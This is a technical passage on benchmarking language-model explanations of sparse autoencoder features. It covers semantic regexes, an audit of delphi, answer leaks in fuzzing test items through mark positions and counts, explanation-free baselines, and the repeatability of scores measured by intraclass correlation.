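A context can be wrapped around any of these. The description `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple". The instructions tell the explainer to look for a pattern inside the marks, then check whether all the examples share a topic. It should add the topic only if the pattern doesn't already make it clear.

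The language discourages whole-context explanations but doesn't rule them out, because a field can be a topic. In one of the worked examples for the explainer, long stretches of text about asylum seekers and human rights workers are marked, and the model answer is `[:field human rights legislation:]`. That description doesn't explain why "authorities" is unmarked in one of the texts.

Boggust and colleagues compared the language with two established prompts for plain-language explanations, using 100 features per layer. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all the descriptions. The mean fuzzing scores were:

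| Features | Semantic regexes | Plain language, prompt from Paulo and colleagues | Plain language, prompt from Bills and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The paper describes semantic regexes as on a par with natural language. This is generous for fuzzing, where the better plain-language prompt scored 0.05 to 0.09 higher. The paper also reports a statistical test of whether the regexes were at most 5 per cent worse, and it does not list fuzzing among the measures that passed.

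The fuzzing comparison also used a different marking threshold for each method. In correctly marked items, the program marked tokens above 60 per cent of the maximum activation for the better plain-language prompt, but above 30 per cent for the regexes. The lower threshold produces more marks, so the scorer is more likely to reject a correct item. This can't be the main reason for the gap, though, because the regexes also trailed by 0.05 to 0.07 on detection, which doesn't use marks. Unfamiliarity with the regex language may also contribute. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o-mini, the fuzzing gap on 520 GPT-2 features narrowed from 0.06 to 0.04.

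These scores are also weak evidence of whether the token part helps with localisation. All the wrongly marked items were contexts taken from other features, so $m$ was 0 and a scorer could reject most of them by topic. The football example in the printed fuzzing prompt has the sample answer [1,0,1,0,1], which accepts the item with a wrong mark on "to the" and rejects the one with marks on "running backs" and "end". The same list is the correct answer to the corresponding detection example, so it may have been copied by mistake. If the scorer received this prompt, the example taught it to accept wrong marks when the topic is right.

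A small set of items shows what a better test would need. One of their examples is a feature for the length of prison sentences, with "spent four years living in California" as a near miss. The table adds invented items and assumes the scorer applies each explanation literally. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Item | Right answer | "Text about prison sentences" | "Durations" | "Durations in text about prison sentences" |
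|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge gave him «30 years» in prison. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The judge gave him 30 years in «prison». | No | **Yes** | No | No |
| She spent «four years» living in California. | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| The «museum» opens at ten. | No | No | No | No |

The second item shows when an explanation is missing the token part, and the third shows when it is missing the context part. Items like the last one, with a random mark in unrelated text, can't distinguish between the three explanations. This kind of test is easy to run with the formal language because a program can delete either part of a description and score what remains.

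Boggust and colleagues also ran a study with people, which gives better support for the remedy. They asked 24 AI experts from their own organisation to read descriptions of GPT-2 features, then write three phrases that should activate each feature and one near miss that shouldn't. They then measured how much more the best of the three phrases activated the feature than the near miss did. Semantic regexes did at least as well as plain language on 9 of the 12 features.

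One exception is a feature that is active on days of the week within full sentences. Its regex was `[:field days of the week:]`, and many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The plain-language description mentioned specific events, which led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly. The study can't show how often the regexes would help in general, because it covered only 12 features, which the researchers chose by hand from those with accurate descriptions of both kinds.

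### Cases from an audit of delphi

Another remedy is to investigate each feature more thoroughly before explaining it. Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow (poor sensitivity), and seven missed that the feature was better described by its effect on the output. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

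They then built an agent, a language model that can test its own hypotheses on new text. For a feature related to recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate the feature. The word wasn't enough, so the explanation had to include the context. The sentence about California served as the same kind of check.

In another case, the agent corrected the token part. Delphi had attributed a feature to the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television. These words often appear together, as in "on television", so a detection test might barely distinguish the two explanations. Fuzzing could distinguish them, because a scorer looking for "on" would reject correct marks on "television".

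An explanation with both a token part and a context part can still score poorly if neither part excludes much text. Two other explanations from the audit have both parts, but "month names in temporal contexts" scored 0.95 and 0.99, while "function words in narrative text" scored 0.39 and 0.68 (the first figure in each pair appears to be detection). Month names are rare and nearly always occur in a temporal context, so the first explanation rules out most text. Function words are in almost every sentence and much text is narrative, so the second rules out little.

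More precise wording can also lower the score. Delphi's explanation of one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 0.975 on detection. A human expert specified that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation includes the location required in the reply to the fairness objection, but it scored 0.59 on detection. It covers everything in Delphi's version, so the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, probably misapplied the longer description.

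The extra investigation didn't raise the fuzzing scores on average. Across the 27 features, the mean was 0.79 for delphi's explanations, 0.77 for the agent's and 0.59 for the human experts'. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better by their own criteria, which include clear boundaries and coverage of weak activations. They suspect that the added qualifications confused the scorer. That is plausible for "so far", but with one scorer and 27 features, it is hard to rule out that some of the human explanations were less accurate.

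## When the marks give the answer away

A high fuzzing score is evidence for an explanation only if the test items are hard to answer without it. Chen's preprint of October 2026 shows that many are easy to answer from the marks alone. On Neuronpedia's stored runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, the rule "answer yes if the centre token has a mark" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and a rule based only on the number of marks had 0.969. The language models that scored the same items averaged 0.838, although they could use both the explanation and the text.

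Chen calls such rules explanation-free. They can use the positions and number of the marks, but not the explanation or the words of the passage. Researchers have used similar baselines to expose flaws in other benchmarks. For example, a model that sees only the second of two sentences can often do better than chance at judging whether it follows from the first.

### Why the centre mark reveals the answer

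Neuronpedia's program builds the GPT-2 items in four steps:

1. It finds the token with the strongest activation and cuts a 17-token window around it. In 91.3 per cent of the activating contexts, this peak is on the ninth token, the centre of the window.
2. It marks every token with at least 0.3 of the window's maximum activation. The peak always meets this threshold, so it always gets a mark.
3. For each wrongly marked item, it takes a non-activating context and picks random positions to mark. Before each pick it resets its random number generator to the same starting value (the seed), so all the wrongly marked items for a feature have marks in the same positions.
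4. Those positions almost never include the ninth token.

The invented items below show the result. Each word or punctuation mark counts as one token, and both wrongly marked items have marks on tokens 3, 6, 12 and 14.

| Text shown to the scorer | Right answer | Mark on token 9? | Number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three days at sea the captain finally «returned» to the harbour with an empty hold. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
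| Frozen pizzas «are» on sale «this» week at every shop in «town» while «stocks» last, staff | No | No | 4 |
| The museum «opens» at ten «on» weekdays and closes early when «the» weather «turns» cold or wet | No | No | 4 |

The last two columns are enough to answer all three items, even for someone who can't read English.

The centre rule's balanced accuracy of 0.979 means that it accepts at least 95.8 per cent of the correctly marked items, even if it rejects every wrongly marked one. That is above 91.3 per cent because the ninth token can pass the threshold without being the peak. The rule beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on 312 of that model's 500 runs and lost on 59. It beat Llama 3.1 70B on 437 runs and lost on 23.

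A different seed might have put a wrong mark on the ninth token and broken this rule. But the wrongly marked items would still have had identical marks, so another position would probably have revealed the answer.

### The number of marks

Wrongly marked items have more marks than correctly marked ones, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9, because the threshold in step 2 applies only to the correctly marked items. The equal proportions in Neuronpedia's stated settings therefore don't hold for the marks shown to the scorer.

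All the wrongly marked items for a feature have the same number of marks, $n$. Chen's count rule answers no if an item has exactly $n$ marks and yes otherwise, so it rejects every wrongly marked item and errs only on correctly marked items that also have $n$ marks. A score of 0.969 implies that about 6 per cent of correctly marked items have $n$ marks. Nobody tells a scorer what $n$ is, but a scorer that sees several items at once could notice that some have the same unusually large number of marks.

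The newer Gemma runs on Neuronpedia have no useful centre cue. Their windows are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere in them, so the centre rule scores only 0.552. The count cue remains, because the wrongly marked items again have about twice as many marks as the correctly marked ones. The count rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers, and scores higher than they do on 24 of the 27 runs.

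### The fixed mark in current delphi

Delphi doesn't centre its windows by default. Chen used a recent version of its code to build items for 50 GPT-2 features. Each window has 32 tokens, numbered 0 to 31. The peak was at index 24 in 2.8 per cent of the test windows, close to the 3.1 per cent expected if every position were equally likely.

However, the code always puts a mark at index 24 of a wrongly marked item. It calculates this position as the window length minus a quarter of that length, 32 − 8 = 24, and adds at least one more mark at a position set by the seed. Only 4.3 per cent of correctly marked items have a mark at index 24. The rule "answer yes unless index 24 has a mark" therefore accepts 95.7 per cent of the correctly marked items and rejects all of the wrongly marked ones:

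$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left[(1 - 0.043) + 1\right] \approx 0.978$$

On Neuronpedia's GPT-2 items, a mark in the telltale position means yes. In delphi it means no.

The fixed mark is probably left over from a sensible precaution. When delphi centres its windows, it puts the peak at index 24, so a wrong mark there makes the two kinds of item look more alike, and the rule for index 24 scores 0.491, about chance. But the setting that controls centring works backwards, as described earlier, so by default the program applies the precaution to uncentred windows, which don't need it.

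Even with centred windows, a second mark reveals the answer. The seed puts a wrong mark at index 31, the last token, and a rule based on that position scores 0.994. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

| Test items | Best position rule | Count rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
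| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default windows, 50 features | 0.978 | 0.944 | Not run |
| Delphi, centred windows, 50 features | 0.994 | 0.935 | Not run |

The delphi figures describe only the test items, because no language model scored the items. Chen also added the special token at the start of each text, which delphi doesn't do, so an ordinary delphi run may give slightly different numbers. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, also uses centred windows, but it shows them without marks, as a detection test, so neither kind of rule applies.

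Information also leaks through the explanation, because delphi shows the explainer 10 of the 50 test contexts. Suppose a scorer accepts 90 per cent of the contexts that the explainer saw and 70 per cent of the rest. If all 50 are activating contexts, the overlap raises the acceptance rate from 70 to 74 per cent and balanced accuracy by 0.02. This effect is small, but it favours explainers that describe particular examples over those that find the general pattern, so it could change the result of a close comparison.

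Neither EleutherAI nor Neuronpedia appears to have published a reply or a fix. Either could change its code without announcing it, so the safest check is to print a few dozen wrongly marked items and look at where the marks are.

### The most that marks alone can reveal

Chen also derives the highest score that any rule based only on the marks can reach. This score depends on the total variation distance, which measures how much the distribution of marks differs between the two kinds of item.

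The total variation distance compares how often mark patterns occur in correctly marked items and in wrongly marked items. Each group of patterns, such as "one or two marks" or "a mark on token 9", covers some share of the correctly marked items and some share of the wrongly marked ones. The distance is the largest gap between these two shares for any group. It is 0 if every pattern is equally common in both kinds of item, and 1 if the two kinds have no pattern in common.

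These invented shares show how it works for the number of marks:

| Number of marks | Correctly marked items | Wrongly marked items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.55 |

The gap is largest for the group of all patterns that are more common in correctly marked items, which here are the patterns with one or two marks. This group makes up 0.80 of correctly marked items and 0.10 of incorrectly marked items, so the distance is 0.70.

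Now let $p_+(s)$ be the share of correctly marked items with pattern $s$, $p_-(s)$ the share of wrongly marked ones, and $g(s)$ the probability that a rule answers yes to that pattern. The rule's balanced accuracy is half the sum of its acceptance and rejection rates, which rearranges to

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \sum_s g(s)\,\bigl(p_+(s) - p_-(s)\bigr)\right]$$

Since $g(s)$ is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the rule always answers yes to patterns with a positive difference and no to all the others. The sum is then the total of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance (TV). So for every rule based only on the marks,

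$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}\right)$$

In the example, the limit is ½ × 1.70 = 0.85. Answering "yes" only when an item has one or two marks reaches this limit by accepting 80 per cent of the correctly marked items and rejecting 90 per cent of the wrongly marked ones.

The formula also gives a minimum distance for a known score. The centre rule scores 0.979 on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 items, so the distance between their mark patterns is at least 2 × 0.979 − 1 = 0.958, almost the maximum.

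The limit doesn't apply to scorers that read the text. A language model can exceed it by using the explanation well, but it can also use other clues in the words, which this calculation doesn't cover.

### Taking the wrong marks from correct items

If the mark patterns have the same distribution in both kinds of item, the distance is 0 and every rule based only on marks has an expected score of 0.5. Chen's remedy is to copy mark positions from the correctly marked items. For each wrongly marked item, the program picks a random correctly marked item with the same feature and window length, and marks the same positions.

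With equal numbers of both kinds, the program can copy the pattern of marks from each correctly marked item to one non-activating window. Suppose three correctly marked items have marks on token 5, on tokens 11 and 12, and on token 20. Three non-activating windows then get the same patterns. A rule that accepts items marked on tokens 11 and 12 accepts one of each kind, and any other rule based only on the pattern of marks also accepts equal numbers of both. The rule therefore accepts correctly marked items and non-activating windows at the same rate, so its score is exactly 0.5.

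With 20 correctly marked items and only 5 wrongly marked ones, the program can't copy every pattern. The expected score is still 0.5, but a single run can differ from that by chance. For a rule that accepts half of the patterns, the typical difference is about 0.1. This is another reason to use more wrongly marked items.

Chen derived this method but did not build or score any items with it. In practice it would raise at least two difficulties.

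Copying marks suits non-activating contexts better than activating ones. In an activating context, a copied mark can fall on a token where the feature is active, which makes the mark correct. The program would have to discard such draws, and the remaining patterns would no longer match exactly. If the windows are centred on an active token, it would have to discard nearly every draw, because nearly every copied pattern includes the centre. This matters for the more direct form of the test, which puts wrong marks on inactive tokens of activating contexts. With centred windows, the centre rule is close to perfect on these items, since the centre can never have a wrong mark. Kurochkin and colleagues centred their windows and used activating contexts for a quarter of their items. Chen didn't examine those items, but they may have the same weakness.

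Cutting the windows at random offsets avoids most of this problem. Chen did build windows that way for simulation, choosing the peak's position uniformly within a 64-token window. In an earlier attempt, Chen chose only from the positions that each passage allowed, and the peaks clustered at the two ends of the window. Chen discarded that set before scoring anything.

A copied pattern can also look odd in its new text. Marks on two neighbouring tokens may cover the phrase "circle back" in one passage, but the end of one word and the start of another in the next. Even though both kinds of item have the same mark patterns, a scorer could reject the second item without using the explanation, because nobody would highlight half a word. Copying marks only to places where they cover whole words would help, but would make the match slightly less exact.

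### Whether the scorers used the marks

A shortcut in the items doesn't prove that the scorers used it, and Chen could test this only on reconstructed marks. The version of the code behind those marks is uncertain, but its marking rules didn't change after November 2024, and the stored runs began after that. Chen plans to release the analysis code on publication, which would let others check the reconstruction.

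An error in the reconstruction would affect the centre rule more than the count rule. The stored activations determine the marks in the correctly marked items and the number of wrong marks. Only the positions of the wrong marks depend on the seed. If those positions were truly random, 3.6 marks in a 17-token window would include the centre about 21 per cent of the time. Chen calculated that the centre rule would then score 0.880. It would beat the stored scorers on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a clear difference (p = 0.16). The count rule would still score 0.969.

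Chen tested whether scorers followed the centre cue by looking at items from the first 50 GPT-2 features where the cue gives the wrong answer. Each scorer had only 16 such items, of which 11 were correctly marked without a mark on the centre token and 5 were wrongly marked with one.

| Scorer | Correct items without a centre mark accepted | Correct items with a centre mark accepted | Wrong items with a centre mark rejected |
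|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 of 11 | 69 per cent | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 of 11 | 79 per cent | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 of 11 | 76 per cent | 5 of 5 |

A scorer that followed the centre rule would have rejected the 11 correct items without a centre mark and accepted the 5 wrong items with one. These scorers mostly did the opposite. They also rejected between a fifth and a third of the correct items with a centre mark, which the rule would have accepted. So they clearly weren't applying the rule, but 16 items are too few to exclude a weak influence. The 5 wrong items may all come from a single feature, since each run has 5 wrongly marked items with the same positions.

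The evidence on the number of marks is harder to interpret. Features on which the count rule did well tended to get higher scores from the language models, with Spearman correlations of 0.30 to 0.31. The Pearson correlations were weaker, at 0.11 to 0.19, and compatible with zero. Chen notes that the link could come from the cue or from how sharply a feature activates, since sharp features may be easier to explain.

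A direct experiment would rescore the same texts with only as many wrong marks as the correct items have marks. If the scorer still rejected as many of the wrongly marked texts, the number of marks didn't matter. A drop in rejections would be ambiguous, because each extra wrong mark also gives the scorer another chance to detect a word that doesn't fit the explanation.

### Whether the rankings change

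If a shortcut raised every score equally, the scores would be misleading as absolute numbers, but the ranking of features would stay the same. Chen tested the ranking with simulation scores, since centred windows can inflate those too. Predicting activity only on the centre token gives a mean correlation with the real activations of 0.73 on Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 windows and 0.003 on the windows that Chen cut at random offsets.

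Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed options, simulated 49 features on both sets of windows. Its mean score fell from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The two sets also differ in window length and in the share of non-activating text, so the centring may not explain the whole drop.

Before running the comparison, Chen wrote down that centring would count as harmful only if the stored scores followed the centre rule's results more closely than they followed the scores on the new windows. The stored scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the centre rule's results and 0.73 with the new scores, so Chen found no evidence that centring reorders the features.

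This is weak reassurance for fuzzing. The test didn't use marks, so it couldn't detect harm from their number or from fixed positions such as index 24. It also covered only one simulator and one autoencoder. When Chen tried the same criterion on artificial rankings, it signalled harm only when the centring had a weight of about 0.6 or more, so the criterion could miss a milder reordering.

Chen also tested whether the choice between explanations depends on the windows. Neuronpedia has 105 explanations for the 49 features, usually two per feature. The same explanation scored best on both sets of windows for 36 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. But the best explanation differed between two halves of the same set about as often as it did between the two sets, so ten windows per feature were too few to settle the question.

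The shortcut did matter for a model trained on the stored windows. Chen trained a small text encoder to predict which tokens activate a feature, using 360 features, and tested it on 100 others. The encoder scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438, or 83 per cent as much, when trained without them. The version trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on the windows with random offsets. Training a small scorer on stored test items can therefore teach it the layout of the items more than the meaning of the explanations.

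Going back to the older simulation benchmark doesn't avoid the problem. For each neuron, OpenAI's published files list the five passages that activate it most strongly first. Predicting activity on every token of those five passages, and none elsewhere, gives a mean correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, but the comparison shows that a simulator can get a respectable score by recognising the right passages without identifying which tokens in them activate the neuron. Jev scored 0.197 on this benchmark, 0.037 more than GPT-4, but about 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages. Chen therefore recommends also reporting the correlation within passages.

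### What to report beside the score

Researchers can check whether a fuzzing score could come from the items instead of the explanation by comparing it with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation and with the scorer's own score when the explanations are shuffled.

The rule uses only a record of the marks, so it requires no calls to a language model. Reasonable candidates are one rule for each position in the window and one for the number of marks, each tried in both directions. Reporting the best of many rules exaggerates the problem, because with few items some rule will do well by luck. It is fairer to choose the rule on half of the features and report its score on the other half.

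In the shuffled control, the scorer judges the same items with the same marks but uses an explanation written for another feature. A score well above 0.5 then comes from the items or from explanations that happen to fit several features. Chen ran this control for detection, where Jev's mean score fell from 0.803 to 0.504, and for simulation on the windows with random offsets, where it fell from 0.331 to 0.013. The preprint has no shuffled results for fuzzing, but Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.51 for unrelated explanations, which suggests that their scorer gained little from the marks alone. The control doubles the scoring cost of every feature it covers, but a sample is enough. At $676 per 100,000 features for Llama 3.1 70B, a sample of 1,000 would cost about $7.

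Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation, and if it falls to that rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. The average scores on both of Neuronpedia's stored sets fail the first condition. That condition is arguably too strict on its own. A scorer that gets 0.84 with the real explanations and 0.50 with shuffled ones is using the explanations, even if a rule could get 0.98 on the same items.

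But the shuffled control can miss a subtler use of the marks. With an unrelated explanation, almost nothing fits, so the scorer may reject every item and get 0.5. With the real explanation, some items are borderline, and the number of marks could tip the decision. Both numbers are therefore useful, as these invented results show:

| Fuzzing score | Best explanation-free rule | Shuffled explanations | Likely reading |
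|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.51 | The score depends on the explanations. |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.51 | The scorer uses the explanations, but the marks may help with borderline items. |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.70 | Much of the score probably comes from the marks. |
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.70 | The text gives clues, such as marks on half-words, or the explanations fit many features. |

In the second and third cases, the remedy is to rebuild the items with windows cut at random offsets and wrong marks copied from the correct items, then rerun the rules before paying for any scoring. If the best rule still scores well above 0.5 on features that weren't used to choose it, the position or mark count it uses shows which part of the program to fix.

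## How repeatable the score is and what it can compare

Even when the test items contain no shortcuts, a fuzzing score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what a worthless explanation would score on the same items and how much the score would change if someone repeated the test with other examples.

### Baselines that give the score a scale

Paulo and colleagues tested several things besides the features of trained autoencoders, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer:

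| What they scored | Median fuzzing score | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated explanations | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| Features of an untrained autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Neurons of Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B autoencoder, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B autoencoder, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.86 |
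| Llama 3.1 8B autoencoder, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.86 |

For the two neuron rows, a neuron counted as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active neurons on that token. Raising the limit to 256 lowered the median for Gemma's neurons from 0.62 to 0.59.

The untrained autoencoder scores 0.55, slightly above the 0.50 expected by chance, probably because even a random direction in the model's internal numbers responds to some tokens more than others. This makes 0.55 the better baseline for judging what training an autoencoder achieved. Gemma's neurons score a third as far above this baseline as the larger Gemma autoencoder does, since (0.62 − 0.55)/(0.76 − 0.55) = 0.33. Llama's neurons show no improvement over the baseline, if the same baseline holds for Llama.

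The gap between the two Gemma autoencoders is too large to be chance if each median comes from about 500 features, the size of the paper's main test set. Each median then has a standard error of about 0.008, so a gap of 0.03 is nearly three standard errors of the difference. But about 30 per cent of the larger autoencoder's features were active on fewer than 200 tokens, too few to test, compared with about 10 per cent of the smaller one's. Rarer features may also have narrower explanations, which randomly marked tokens seldom fit. The higher score therefore doesn't prove that the larger autoencoder's features are easier to understand.

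These baselines apply only to this recipe and scorer. Moving the wrong marks into activating contexts would probably change every row, so a new study needs to score its own unrelated explanations. If it compares autoencoders, it also needs to score an untrained autoencoder.

### The examples shown to the explainer

The score also depends on which activating contexts the explainer saw. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them and tested every explanation on contexts from all ten deciles:

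| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating contexts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations written from the strongest contexts were better at excluding non-activating text but worse at recognising weaker activations. Embedding scoring ranks the strongest contexts first, so the best way to choose examples depends on which score is used.

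The median changed by 0.04, but the scores of some individual features changed much more. Replacing the strongest examples with ones from the whole range raised the "buffer" feature's fuzzing score by 0.15 and lowered the food feature's by 0.32.

The number of examples shown to the explainer affects the score about as much as their source does. The median was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. Two studies of the same autoencoder could therefore report noticeably different medians just because one showed the explainer 10 strongly activating contexts and the other showed 40 from across the range of activations.

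### Measuring repeatability

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examined how much a feature's score changes when a researcher changes one part of the pipeline. It used autoencoders for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 active features per experiment.

The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

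$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between the features' true average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's scores when the test is repeated. The ICC would be 1 if every feature got exactly the same score each time, and 0 if the differences between features were all noise.

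These invented scores show how it works:

| Feature | First draw | Second draw | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| F | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Each feature's two scores differ by 0.04, so the within-feature variance is 0.04²/2 = 0.0008. The means of A, B and C have a variance of 0.0199. Each mean averages two scores, so half the within-feature variance, 0.0004, contributes to that figure as noise. Subtracting it leaves a between-feature variance of 0.0195, and the ICC is 0.0195/(0.0195 + 0.0008) = 0.96.

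For D, E and F, the means have a variance of 0.0009. The same subtraction leaves 0.0005, and the ICC is 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.0008) = 0.38. The test is equally precise for both groups, but the second group's scores are so close that a shift of 0.04 changes their order. A low ICC can therefore mean that the test is noisy, that the features have similar scores, or both.

The table shows the study's ICC values for fuzzing and detection:

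| What changed | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.151 | 0.414 |
| Draw: five random sets of 10 contexts from the 100 strongest | 0.349 | 0.162 | 0.178 | 0.071 |
| Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini | 0.295 | 0.129 | 0.747 | 0.846 |
| Paraphrase: the original explanation or one of three rewordings | 0.240 | 0.267 | 0.824 | 0.926 |

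The study follows the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. All eight fuzzing values are poor. The detection values are good under paraphrase, good or nearly good when the explainer changes, and poor across draws and corpora.

The low values for corpus are partly legitimate, because a feature can do different things in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature got an explanation about bacteria and infection from the Pile and one about computer viruses from GitHub code. But the study also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, and differences in the kind of text are a less convincing reason there because both are general collections of web text.

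Across draws, fuzzing has the highest ICC of the study's four metrics, ahead of detection, simulation and purity. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations occur in texts that express the explained concept. Simulation and purity have slightly negative ICCs, but this may reflect a problem with the draws themselves. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another, and Apertus had almost the same pattern on the same two draws. Independent random samples for so many features would hardly move the average, so something that affected many features at once probably changed between draws. Fuzzing's lead over detection is better evidence of its repeatability, because the average scores for both were steady across draws.

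### Whether fuzzing can stand alone

The study concludes that fuzzing "should not be used as a stand-alone reliability measure". It argues that a score that changes when someone rewords an explanation reflects the wording instead of the meaning. It also cites confidence intervals that include zero for corpus and explainer. The explainer interval includes zero on both models, but the corpus interval does so only on Apertus. On Pythia, the corpus interval runs from 0.007 to 0.153.

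This conclusion is doubtful mainly because the fuzzing test hardly worked in this study. Average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, about the same as the scores for unrelated explanations and the untrained autoencoder in the earlier table. The items may have been harder than those Paulo and colleagues used, or the explanations may have been worse. The study didn't test unrelated explanations or an untrained autoencoder, so we can't tell which. Either way, a test that barely separates good explanations from bad ones can't rank features consistently.

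The small number of items per feature is also a problem. For detection, the study used 10 activating and 10 non-activating sequences per feature. It doesn't give a number for fuzzing, but the scores in its examples are all multiples of 0.05, as they would be with yes/no answers on 10 items of each kind. Some features probably had fewer items, because each corpus had only 320,000 tokens. Of the 258 Pythia features with any activating sequences in the Pile, 115 had fewer than ten.

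In the draw experiment on Pythia, the scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, which is less than expected with so few items. If the scorer had a 54 per cent chance of accepting each of 10 correctly marked items and of rejecting each of 10 wrongly marked ones, chance alone would have given a standard deviation of 0.11. The scores may have varied so little because the scorer gave the same answer to almost every item. For example, a scorer that accepts all 10 correctly marked items and 9 of the 10 wrongly marked ones scores 0.55. Separate rates for accepting correctly marked items and rejecting wrongly marked ones would show whether this happened.

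It is also unclear exactly what the scorer judged, because the paper describes the test in three ways:

- The main text describes a judgement on whether the marked tokens represent the feature, scored token by token.
- The appendix describes hiding tokens in activating sequences and asking whether the original token would activate the feature.
- The printed prompt asks for one answer per passage and includes the usual rule that every marked token must fit.

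If the program used the prompt as printed, the scorer judged whole passages, and the references to individual tokens and hidden words are mistakes. The reference to activating sequences suggests that the wrong marks were in activating contexts, as in EleutherAI's 2024 method. That would help explain the low averages, since a scorer can't reject wrongly marked passages by topic.

Fuzzing's low ICC is only partly due to a narrow spread of scores across features, as with features D, E and F. In the paraphrase experiment on Pythia, fuzzing scores also varied more within a feature than detection scores did. The overall standard deviation was about 0.09 for fuzzing and 0.11 for detection. Multiplying each by $\sqrt{1-\text{ICC}}$ gives the typical variation within a feature, about 0.08 for fuzzing and 0.05 for detection.

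Some of that noise may come from the choice of marked tokens rather than the wording of the explanation. The study scored the original explanation and its paraphrases on the same sequences, so the detection items stayed the same. For fuzzing, the program also had to choose which tokens to mark incorrectly. If it chose new ones for each paraphrase, the scorer judged different items each time. The paper doesn't specify whether the marks stayed the same. Repeating the experiment with fixed marks would show whether they contributed to the noise.

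The study gives good reason to distrust how a small fuzzing test ranks individual features when scores are near chance. It is much weaker evidence against a test with 100 items of each kind and a median score of 0.76. Using detection alongside fuzzing is sensible either way, because the two find different faults.

### Comparing autoencoders

The study's main finding is that the choice of pipeline affects scores more than the type of autoencoder does. For fuzzing, it attributes nearly all of the variation to the corpus, draw, explainer and paraphrase, and almost none to the autoencoder. But a comparison of autoencoders averages scores over many features, which cancels out much of the noise in individual scores.

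The average fuzzing scores for Pythia were much steadier than the ICC values suggest:

| What varied | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.533 | 0.572 |
| Draw | 0.534 | 0.543 |
| Explainer | 0.550 | 0.555 |
| Paraphrase | 0.563 | 0.567 |
| Type of autoencoder | 0.545 | 0.554 |

The choice of corpus was the only factor that changed the average score clearly more than the type of autoencoder did. A researcher can remove that effect by testing all the autoencoders on the same corpus. The differences between autoencoder types were about the size of the sampling error, too small to support a ranking. The scores in the table were also too close to chance to show that the types are equally interpretable.

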